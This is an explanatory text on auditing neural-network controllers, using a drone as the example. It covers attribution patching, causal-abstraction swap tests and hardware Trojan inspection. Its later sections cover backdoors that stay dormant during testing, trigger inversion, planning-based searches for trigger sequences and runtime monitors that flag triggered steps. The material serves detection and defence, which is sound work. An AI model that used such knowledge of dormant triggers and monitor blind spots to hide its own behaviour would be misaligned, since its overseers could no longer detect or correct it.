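Auditors can also use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a knock-out while leaving the network intact. Anyone who has the weights can usually make a copy and knock parts out directly, so the method mainly saves time in networks with very many parts. It may also help when a supplier will calculate the estimates on its own machines but won't release or alter the controller.

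Let M be the output of interest, a the part's present value and a′ the replacement value. The true effect of the knock-out is M(a′) − M(a), and the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The auditor can estimate the effect of knocking out a part by multiplying the change in the part's value by the slope of the output with respect to that value. If the slope is 3 and the knock-out would lower the value by 0.2, the estimated effect is a drop of 0.6. The gradient calculation used in training finds the slopes for all the parts in one backward pass through the network, so the auditor gets estimates for all the drone's 100 units at once.

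The slope of an output is useful only if the output varies smoothly, as a motor command does. The slope of a crash count is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in one unit hardly ever turns a safe flight into a crash. Logic cells that output only 0 or 1 have no useful slope either.

The estimate also assumes that the slope is constant from a to a′. Suppose the output is tanh(5a), which rises steeply near zero and flattens out close to 1, and the part's value is a = 1. Setting a to 0 lowers the output from 0.9999 to 0, but the slope at a = 1 is only 0.0009, so the estimated loss is 0.0009. The part looks irrelevant even though the whole output depends on it. The estimate can also be too large. At a = 0 the slope is 5, so raising a to 1 has an estimated effect of 5 but a true effect of about 1.

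One remedy is to include the curvature, which describes how fast the slope is changing:

$$\hat\Delta_2=(a'-a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}+\tfrac12\,(a'-a)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a^2}$$

Another is to divide the path from a to a′ into steps. For the tanh example, the results are:

| Method | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Slope at a = 1 | 0.0009 |
| Slope and curvature at a = 1 | 0.005 |
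| Slope and curvature in five equal steps | 0.90 |
| Average slope at a = 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.998 |
| Actual knock-out | 0.9999 |

Measuring curvature alone hardly helps because the curve has almost no slope or curvature at a = 1. The other two remedies work because they measure the steep section of the curve. They also set the network part to values it does not have in the intact network, so the auditor needs a model that can be run with altered values.

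### How accurate the estimates are in real networks

Most measurements of accuracy come from language models, where researchers usually take the replacement value from a contrasting text. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates for individual connections with the true effects and found a fairly weak relation (R² = 0.27). Judging by the slope of the fitted line, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

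Flat regions like the one in the tanh example cause some of the errors. *AtP* (2024) traced many missed parts to attention heads whose attention shares were close to their limits and so barely responded to small changes. Its correction calculates the new attention shares exactly and uses slopes only for the rest of the network.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the ordinary slopes with coefficients calculated by rules that treat some of the network's varying terms as constants. They tested this on sentences such as "Ann and Bob went to the park. Bob gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Ann". For the blocks of ordinary hidden units in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and true effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. However, estimates that were all half the true value would correlate perfectly, so a high correlation does not guarantee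 the right sizes, which an auditor needs when comparing an effect with a tolerance.

The curvature correction has had mixed results. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined four cases, in which the tasks were completing sentences with the right name and recalling facts. They measured the average error for the five most influential components as a percentage of the range of true effects.

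| Model and task | Slope only | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The single-step correction more than doubled the error for Pythia because the change in the components' values was too large for one step. For Gemma, even five steps left an error of more than half the range. The five-step version also needs ten backward passes for each component and text, so it loses some of the method's speed advantage.

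Zhang and Wang found that most of the error arises in the layers after the component. An auditor who looks only at a unit's own curve may therefore miss most of the error. In their tests, a correction based on that curve alone gave errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

They also propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the slope estimate. In the tanh example the score is about 5, far above their suggested limit of 0.3, so it flags the estimate even though the one-step correction fails. On Pythia-410M, a limit of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score is therefore a reasonable way to choose which estimates to check.

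If the auditor may switch off a few parts, measuring those parts exactly can improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured 256 neurons exactly in each layer they tested. Some of these neurons were a sample covering the whole range of estimates, and the others were those with the largest estimates. They then adjusted the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

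The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error almost doubled on two of three tasks. They had a similar problem when they used errors from earlier texts to correct a component's average effect over many texts. The correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% for factual questions in two models but increased it by 52% for the name task in one of them, probably because the measured cases were a biased sample.

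All these corrections are meant to estimate the effect of knocking out one part at a time. Even a perfect estimate would therefore miss a part if a spare can take over its work.

### Inspecting a chip for unwanted circuits

When the controller depends on a physical chip, the auditor may also want to know whether someone has added a circuit to it. Engineers call such an addition a hardware Trojan. To look for one without damaging the chip, they can compare its side channels with those of a trusted chip.

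*ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a test of this kind, which measures electrical impedance from a neighbouring region of the same device. The researchers used a standard encryption circuit with and without a Trojan that leaks the secret key through the chip's power use. They took 500 recordings of the clean circuit as a reference, then compared it separately with another 500 from the clean circuit and 500 from the altered one. The second clean set is a control, because a method that found a difference between two clean sets would raise false alarms.

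A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Suppose one chip in 10,000 contains a Trojan, and a test detects 99% of Trojans but wrongly flags 1% of clean chips. Only about 1% of the flagged chips would contain a Trojan. A detection rate also applies only to the kinds of Trojan in the test, which may miss smaller or quieter ones.

Chips of the same type differ from one another, which can hide a Trojan's effect. The frequency of Whitley and colleagues' hand-made oscillator varied by nearly 6% from chip to chip, so a Trojan that changed the frequency by 1% would be hard to detect by comparing two chips. The auditor needs several trusted chips to learn the normal range.

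Often there is no trusted chip to compare against. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that interpreting physical inspections without one becomes subjective and error-prone. It identifies a need for external tests that combine electrical measurements with attempts to trigger rare behaviour. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) tries to detect Trojans without a reference by sorting a chip's own electromagnetic measurements into statistical clusters and looking for anomalies. Such a method can work only if the Trojan affects some of the measurements.

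X-ray imaging can show a chip's wires. Ptychography, the method that has given the sharpest images, scans a narrow beam over overlapping spots on the sample, and a computer reconstructs an image from the scattered X-rays. Views from many angles are combined into a three-dimensional model. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2021) showed that such images can recover how the metal wires connect, and USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) describes comparing the image with the original design. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) reports that this 2024 work reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, enough to study individual transistors.

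Preparing a sample often damages the chip, even if the imaging doesn't. The sample for the 4-nanometre image was a piece of a commercial chip less than 5 micrometres across, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. For an earlier image with a resolution of 14.6 nanometres, researchers also cut a small pillar out of a chip, according to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*. A related method, laminography, holds the chip at an angle and can image part of it without cutting that part out.

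Imaging is also slow. The system that Physics World describes took just under a minute to image a square 5 micrometres wide. A square chip 5 millimetres wide contains a million such areas, so imaging all of it would take nearly two years. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, still describe high-resolution methods as too slow for large-scale inspection, although they propose faster ways of scanning. They report resolution but not how often inspectors would find unwanted circuits.

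Finer images also expose the chip to more radiation, which is a serious drawback when the auditor cannot replace the chip. According to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, the number of X-ray photons needed rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution. Improving from 14.6 to 4 nanometres therefore takes about 180 times as many photons for the same volume.

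Even a perfect image of the hardware in an FPGA like Thompson's would not show which circuit is loaded onto it, because the wires and transistors are the same whatever bits its memory holds. For the same reason, an image of the drone's flight computer would not show the weights stored in it. A match with a trusted chip is evidence that nobody altered the hardware, but evolution or training could still have produced an unwanted mechanism in the controller that runs on it.

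### When observation can support a claim of necessity

To call a part necessary, the auditor needs evidence of how the controller behaves when the part's contribution is missing and everything else stays the same. Sometimes an accident provides this evidence, as when a memory fault in one drone of a large fleet fixes one unit's output at its usual average. If the fault changed nothing else, and the drone flies in the same conditions as the others, the auditor can use its record in place of a deliberate knock-out.

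Studying a natural fault still takes as many flights as a deliberate knock-out. Detecting a doubling of the drone's failure rate would take about 23,500 flights with the fault and as many without it, but detecting a rise to 5% would take only about 160 of each. A natural fault is therefore much more likely to reveal a unit whose loss is disastrous than one whose loss does slight harm.

If no such accident has happened, the auditor can knock out parts in a model, provided there is good evidence that the model reacts to knock-outs as the real controller does. Matching the controller's normal behaviour isn't enough. For example, a model of the toy network with only v₁ gives the right output for every input, but no experiment on it could show that the full network needs v₂.

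A harder test is to have the model predict the effects of changes the auditor is allowed to make, such as a longer sensor delay or a lower supply voltage, and then make them. Correct predictions give some confidence in the model, though they don't directly check the effect of losing a part. If the owner permits even a few brief, reversible knock-outs, the auditor should use them to check the model's predictions. As far as safety allows, these should include parts from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, since Zhang and colleagues found that errors among the highest-ranked parts were a poor guide to the rest. Without an intervention, a suitable accident or a model that has passed such tests, the auditor can record a part only as a candidate.

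## Working out what a necessary part does

Knocking out one of the drone's units can show that the unit is necessary, but not what it does. If the drone crashes without a certain unit, that unit might measure tilt, supply a constant, or only cancel another unit's error. Similarly, taking out a radio's fuse silences the radio but doesn't show how it receives a station.

A knock-out only removes information. To find out what information a part carries, the auditor has to replace that information with specific false information and check whether the controller goes wrong in the expected way.

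### Testing an explanation with swaps

Suppose the auditor suspects that one of the drone's hidden units measures how far the drone is tilting to the left. The test has four steps:

1. State what the part computes and how the controller uses it. Here, the unit's output rises with left tilt, and later units use it to level the drone.
2. Predict the effect of a swap. If the unit's value from a moment of 10° left tilt replaces its value in level flight, the motor commands should change by the amount that normally corrects a 10° tilt. Fix the permitted error at this point.
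3. Run the swap in a copy of the controller and leave the other units in that layer alone.
4. Repeat with many other pairs of moments and count the wrong predictions.

The auditor should compare the motor commands immediately after the swap, because once the drone moves, all its later readings change. If only half of the expected correction appears, another unit probably also carries information about the tilt. The auditor may revise the explanation, but must test the new version on new pairs of moments.

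If the unit carries only tilt, replacing its value with one from a moment with the same tilt but a different speed should not change the commands. If the commands do change, the unit carries something besides tilt, which an auditor who tried only swaps expected to change the commands would miss.

### Causal abstraction

The same test can check an explanation of a whole controller. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each step of the algorithm corresponds to a separate group of parts, and changing a step always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to those parts. Real networks rarely fit perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual measure of fit, which is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

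$$\text{swap accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_k;\,P\leftarrow P(x'_k))=A(x_k;\,s\leftarrow s(x'_k))\,\big]$$

Here C is the controller, A is the algorithm, and s is the step that part P supposedly carries out. The current input is x, and x′ is the input that supplies the swapped value.

A small example is a controller with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the answers to "does a equal b?" and "does c equal d?" are the same, and 0 if they differ. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this task with longer inputs. The auditor thinks part P holds the answer to "does a equal b?". A rival explanation is that P only passes on a, and later parts make the comparison.

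Let the present input be a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1. The answers are yes and no, so the output is 0. The two explanations then predict:

| Input that supplies P's new value | Output if P holds "a equals b" | Output if P passes on a |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 1 |

The swap in the top row cannot distinguish between the explanations, but the one below it can. If P passes on a, the auditor's wrong explanation still predicts the output correctly for 128 of the 256 possible input pairs, because b is the same in both inputs. A swap accuracy of 50% is therefore no evidence for an explanation here, and the auditor needs to work out this chance level before judging any score.

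### A game player that plans its moves

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two research teams have examined networks that learned the game by reinforcement learning. Nobody gave these networks a model of what each move leads to, yet they play as though they look ahead. They solve more puzzles if researchers first make them stand still for a few moves, which gives them extra computing time.

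Both networks have three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of values, one for each square of the puzzle, and the network updates every channel three times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that the network stores a plan by representing, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They trained probes, simple formulas for reading this information from the network's values at one square. The probes did far better than similar formulas applied to the puzzle itself. The directions they read out usually joined up into routes, and the routes became more accurate when the network had extra computing time.

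A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues built 400 puzzles with a short and a long route, 200 for the player and 200 for a box. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" at the squares of the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random patterns of similar size.

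| Layer edited | Player's route, probe patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In many cases, random patterns produced the long route about 30% of the time, so the 56.2% rate for boxes in layer 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. The results for the player's route are convincing in every layer.

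In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a separately trained network of the same design in more detail. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many stand for movement in a single direction, so they could read the plan without a probe. They then edited channels during 10,000 moves to make the network choose a different move.

| What the channels represent | Number of channels | Edits that changed the move as intended |
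|---|---|---|
| Future path of a box | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future path of the player | 10 | 53.2% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next move, copied to all squares | 4 | 99.7% |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 | – |
| Positions of targets, boxes or player | 8 | – |
| No label | 21 | – |

They attribute the low figure for the player's path to moves that push a box, which these channels don't influence. Edits based on probes did worse, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player, because the probes also drew on channels that merely vary with the plan.

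The weights show how the network forms its plan. It starts short pieces of route next to the boxes and targets, then extends them square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a failed route and erase it. If two directions compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues tested these claims separately. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, both stayed active after they cut the connections through which one direction suppresses another. When they forced the values at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

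The researchers' most impressive test went beyond the network's training, which used grids 10 squares wide. They reasoned that stronger route-extending weights would keep longer routes stable, so they multiplied those weights by 1.4, and the network solved a puzzle 40 squares wide. An explanation that only summarised the network's past behaviour would not have led them to this change.

In their main edits, both teams wrote constructed values into the network instead of swapping in values recorded from another game. These edits show that the labels can be used to control the network, but the constructed values might never occur in normal play. An auditor could avoid this problem by repeating the tests with recorded values.

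### An evolved agent as a dynamical system

The Sokoban explanation assigns separate jobs to groups of channels. Researchers who study small evolved agents often instead use dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's whole state changes over time. Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* applied it to a simulated agent that evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. According to *May We Have Your Attention*, the analysis covered the agent and its surroundings as one system, then each separately and how they interact, and finally the properties of individual neurons.

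An engineer would probably expect such an agent to contain a circle detector and a diamond detector. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, praises the analysis for addressing behaviour that seems to require this kind of division into sub-problems. The analysis does not establish whether the agent has these detectors.

The main concept is the attractor, a state towards which a system settles if its input stays the same. *Imitation by social interaction?* describes a controller network with a single attractor. Without input, the network settled there after about 1,500 time steps. During an interaction, its input kept switching on and off. This shifted the attractor back and forth between two positions, and the network was always moving towards one of them. This seems to be common, as *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that the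 most flexible evolved controllers frequently have only one attractor, which shifts as the agent interacts with its surroundings.

One neuron is enough to show what this means for an audit. Let its value y follow its input I with a delay:

$$\tau\,\frac{dy}{dt}=I-y$$

The neuron's attractor is at y = I. If τ is one second and the input switches between 0 and 1 every half second, y eventually swings between about 0.38 and 0.62. If the input switches every five seconds, y nearly reaches 0 and 1. The neuron's value therefore depends on the rhythm of the input, which depends partly on how the agent moves. An auditor would learn little about such a neuron by swapping one momentary value. The auditor should predict how changing the rhythm will affect the agent's behaviour, then test the prediction while the agent keeps moving.

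### Several explanations can pass the same tests

An explanation can have perfect swap accuracy without being the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, then searched for every explanation that met the field's usual standards. They found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly alone. On average, the units in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could carry out the steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

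As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

Exclusive-or has only four inputs, so few swaps are available to separate rival explanations. A real controller allows many more swaps, but the problem does not seem to be limited to tiny tasks, since Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

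The way auditors read a network can make the problem worse. If no single unit holds a quantity, researchers can train a translator that converts the values of many units into the steps of an algorithm and back. Sutter and colleagues prove that with an unlimited choice of translators, any algorithm fits any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions such as that every layer retains all the information about the input. In their experiments, complex translators reached 100% swap accuracy on a name-completion task in untrained language models with random weights. But in the comparison task, an algorithm that starts by copying the first input stayed near 50%, apparently because the translator was still too small.

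An auditor can guard against this by deciding in advance to use only single units or simple weighted sums of them. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network also helps. If the explanation fits that copy equally well, its score is evidence about the translator, not the controller.

One reply to the whole objection is that an explanation only has to be useful. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this view with constructive empiricism, the position in philosophy of science that a theory should predict what people can observe and need not describe hidden reality. The reply works well within the operating conditions, where an auditor has no need to choose between two explanations that predict the same motor commands. It is weak for other conditions because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, explanations that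 fit the observed data equally well can differ without limit on new data.

Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account, and simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and justify every part it leaves out, and in combining several kinds of evidence. The Sokoban work combines evidence from channel values, weights, edits and larger puzzles, and its main findings recurred in four other trained networks. A wrong explanation could still pass all those tests, but this is much less likely than passing just one.

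There may also be no test that can settle the matter. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but predict exactly the same results, and physicists use both.

The auditor should keep a list of the explanations tried, because the more are tried, the more likely one is to fit by chance. When two explanations both fit the results, the auditor should look for a swap for which they give different predictions, like the one with a = 0 and b = 0 in the example above. If their predictions differ only outside the operating conditions, the audit record should describe both explanations.

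### When the parts have no separate functions

Thompson and Layzell argued that for some evolved systems, the question "what does this part do?" may have no answer. Human designers divide a problem into smaller ones, so their machines usually have parts with distinct roles, but evolution does not have to work this way. Thompson and Layzell proposed asking precise questions about behaviour instead, such as whether it can change by itself over time. For the tone circuit, they could address that question by pointing to its regular reset, without explaining every cell.

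For the drone, this question is easy to answer if the network has no memory. Its weights are frozen, so the same readings produce the same commands after a year as on the first day. Any drift must come from outside the network, such as from an ageing sensor or a running total in the surrounding code.

If the network has memory, the auditor can start two copies with different memory contents and give them identical readings. If the difference between their memories shrinks by 10% at every step, only about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps, so the memory retains almost nothing from before the test. This test covers only the readings the auditor tried. A general guarantee would require a proof that the difference shrinks for all readings in the operating conditions. If the difference persists, the memory can hold an error indefinitely, and the auditor should ask the developers to make the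 controller reset its memory regularly, then test the altered controller again.

The auditor can also calculate the most that a part could change a motor command. If a unit's output always lies between −1 and 1, and it reaches the command only through a weight of 0.2, a change in that unit can shift the command by at most 0.4. This limit holds in every situation, including untested ones, and the auditor can find it without knowing what the unit does.

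### Measuring what stays unexplained

The simplest measure is the share of parts without an explanation. In the Sokoban network, that is 21 of 96 channels, or 22%. But this measure gives trivial and vital parts equal weight, and a label may explain very little of what a part does.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked their labels by using a formula to predict each channel's values from features of the puzzle and the network's future moves. The predictions had a correlation of 66.4% with the true values for channels that represent a box's path, 48.0% for channels that combine several directions, and 40.2% for unlabelled channels. Squaring the correlations shows that the predictions account for about 44% of the variation in the box channels and 23% in the combined ones. The true shares may be higher, because the formula could not represent rejected plans or values that build up gradually. Still,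 it predicted the combined channels, which have labels, only slightly better than the unlabelled ones.

An auditor usually cares more about behaviour, which Taufeeque and colleagues also tested by erasing the memory that groups of channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing it in the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the network's success by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. To check that the number of channels did not cause the difference, they erased it in a random 37 of the path channels, and success still fell by 41.3%. The network therefore relies mostly on the path channels for memory, but something outside the explained plan also matters. They left a second kind of internal memory out of their analysis, and fixing that memory at its average at the start of each step lowered performance by 21%, which is a direct estimate of how much the simplified account misses.

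For the drone, the auditor can replace each explained unit with a formula that computes exactly what the explanation claims, and hold every unexplained unit at its average output. If the drone then fails in 0.15% of flights instead of 0.1%, the explanation leaves out something that accounts for the 0.05 percentage point increase. The auditor should also replace the explained units one at a time, because errors in two formulas can cancel and make a poor explanation look complete.

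*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a more demanding method, which turns the explanation into a proof. Researchers write a program that uses the network's weights and the explanation to calculate a level of accuracy that the network is certain to reach. Without an explanation, the program might have to try every input, which means 16.8 million inputs for a network that picks the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. An explanation such as "the network attends more to larger numbers" might let the program check only the 4,096 possible pairs of numbers and derive the rest.

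Because the program checks the actual weights, a wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak or useless, but not false. Two incompatible explanations that lead to the same guarantee are equally good for this purpose, so the method avoids much of the dispute about whether explanations are unique.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried the method on small one-layer transformers that pick the largest number. Better understanding led to shorter proofs, and the strength of the guarantee could serve as a grade for the explanation. The main obstacle was that small errors added up, and they had no pattern that an explanation could describe. If ten leftover terms can each shift the output by up to 0.05, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 0.5, although terms of that size with independent random signs would typically add up to only about 0.16. One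 proposed remedy is a weaker but more realistic guarantee about typical cases. A proof of this kind is unlikely soon for the drone, because its network is larger and its commands affect its next readings.

### When to stop

An auditor could keep refining explanations indefinitely, so it is best to set a stopping rule before starting. A reasonable rule is to stop studying a part once its explanation has passed enough new swap tests and the controller stays within its stated tolerance when the explanation replaces the part.

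The number of swaps needed depends on the error rate the auditor can accept. If n randomly chosen swaps produce no wrong predictions, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. It takes 300 swaps without a failure to support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 to support 0.1%. These swaps must not have been used to form the explanation. The auditor should separately run the swaps for which any surviving rival explanation predicts a different result.

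Some parts will never meet this standard. If two more rounds of work don't reduce the unexplained remainder, the auditor should stop and record the part as necessary but unexplained. The record should include the size of the remainder and the answers to any narrower questions, such as how far the part can shift a motor command.

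## Searching for mechanisms that stay inactive during tests

An auditor could explain every necessary unit in the drone's network and still miss a mechanism that never acted during the tests, such as the five hidden units that respond only to an unusual jump in the position reading.

Units whose outputs stay constant in every test flight look unnecessary when they are knocked out. The other methods miss them for the same reason. Attribution patching estimates their effect as zero, and swapping a unit's output between two moments puts back the same value. Measuring the unexplained remainder also misses them, because that test holds each unexplained unit at its average output, which for these units is the constant value.

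If 2.4 million simulated flights contain no such jump, and the simulator matches real conditions, the auditor can be 95% confident that a jump occurs by accident in fewer than about one flight in 800,000. Running more flights of the same kind without seeing a jump lowers that limit, but the limit doesn't apply if somebody can cause the jump on purpose.

### Accidents and backdoors

A controller can acquire a dormant mechanism by accident. Suppose the drone's simulator included a sensor fault in one flight in 10,000, and the drone was high up in nearly all of them. The network could learn to descend steeply whenever the position reading jumps. That response would do little harm at 50 metres but would cause a crash at 2 metres.

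Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call accidental weaknesses of this kind natural Trojans. They describe a US intelligence research programme that started work in 2020 on detecting backdoors in trained networks. One example is a network that learned from its training pictures to always associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut as they would a planted trigger.

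The maker of a backdoor can choose a trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to include. The maker may be someone other than the developer. Reese and colleagues point out that developers often rely on outside data and pretrained networks, which no single organisation can fully check.

To look for mechanisms that arose by accident, an auditor can ask the developers which rare situations their simulator contained, then test the drone in those situations at other heights, speeds and angles. The developers' records may not help the auditor find a backdoor. If the auditor discovers that the drone dives when the position reading jumps, that is reason enough to reject the controller, even though it doesn't show whether anyone intended the dive.

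### Working backwards to a trigger

Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to look for a backdoor in a finished network. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the network. It is fast and works best on small networks when the auditor has a reference set to compare them with, so it might suit the drone's network. However, networks trained in the same simulator might all learn the same accidental habit, and comparing them would not reveal it.

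Trigger inversion works backwards from a change in behaviour to the input that causes it. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, although it needs much more computing. For the drone, the auditor could look for the smallest change δ to the sensor readings x that greatly alters the motor commands C:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{such that}\quad \|C(x+\delta)-C(x)\|\ge\kappa\ \text{ for most normal readings } x$$

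Any working controller responds to its sensors, so the auditor has to set the threshold κ well above the response that a sensor change of that size should cause. An auditor with access to the weights can use slopes to guide the search. But the five dormant units have zero slope during normal flight, like the flat part of the tanh curve, so the search should start from many different readings, including strange ones. The auditor can also go through the list of unnecessary units and search for readings that make the constant ones change their output.

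Detection methods often failed when researchers moved them from one kind of network to another, such as from image recognition to language. Good results on images are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a flight controller.

### Planning a search for trigger sequences

Some triggers are sequences of events, and there are far too many sequences to try at random. If a trigger consists of ten readings in a row, each in one of ten bands, there are ten billion possibilities. A test of 2.4 million flights, each with a different sequence, would cover 0.024% of them.

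Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, search for such sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method common in game-playing programs. The auditor needs a simulator and must be able to see the controller's situation, actions and rewards, but doesn't need its weights. The method looks for actions by an opponent that make the controller fail:

1. Choose a starting situation and an action for the opponent.
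2. Run the simulator forward and reverse the sign of the controller's reward, so that a failure scores highly.
3. Pass high scores back to the earlier actions that led to them.
4. Choose the next action either at random or from the region around the best one so far.
5. Replay the highest-scoring sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in controllers for simulated contests and a simulated wireless network. They ran each search method with 500 random seeds and up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of searches that found at least one working trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second network to search for triggers.

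| Controller | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a two-player contest | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid in a two-player contest | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Wireless network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Wireless network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Wireless network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

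Random search did almost as well as PolicyCleanse on the ant, so that trigger was easy to hit by chance. Planning helped most when the trigger rarely worked. Plan2Cleanse also found no triggers in clean controllers. The percentages come from repeated searches for a limited set of planted backdoors, so they don't measure what share of all backdoors the method would find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating the search with different seeds. Missing rare triggers is a practical limit, separate from the theoretical limits on detection.

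For the drone, the search could control the gusts, the target position and the sensor errors. The intact drone fails in 0.1% of flights, so 1,000 trials would include about one ordinary failure. The auditor should replay each suspicious sequence with fresh noise, then fly a conventional autopilot through it. If the autopilot crashes too, the sequence is probably just too violent for the drone. The search's score must also cover every behaviour the auditor wants to rule out. A score based only on crashes would miss a mechanism that flies the drone smoothly out of its permitted area.

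Plan2Cleanse can also work during operation, searching briefly for a better response when an opponent's action resembles a known trigger. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. In the ant contest, the win rate reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse, which retrains the controller. Each intervention took about 2,000 simulated steps, probably too many for a small flight computer that has to keep a drone level.

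### Monitoring the drone in flight

If the auditor can't find a trigger before deployment, a monitor may still detect when one takes effect. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) flags individual steps at which a controller behaves unusually. The monitor doesn't need the controller's weights, but it needs to record normal behaviour in an environment without triggers.

They fit a Gaussian process to the recordings. This statistical model attaches an uncertainty to each of its predictions, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the examples it has seen. In the simplest case, with one noise-free example at distance d, the uncertainty is

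$$\operatorname{Var}(d)=1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where ℓ sets how quickly the example loses its relevance. The uncertainty is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. A high value means that the controller is doing something it did not do in the recordings.

The model requires a complete episode, but a monitor has to evaluate the current step before the episode ends. Guo and Huang therefore attach endings from recorded episodes to the unfinished episode, calculate the uncertainty with each ending, and average the middle half of the results.

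The model was fitted to 20,000 episodes and tested on seven games. A randomly chosen triggered step scored higher than a randomly chosen normal step about 86% of the time. In a further test on two Atari games with a newer type of backdoor, the monitor detected 75% and 80% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal ones.

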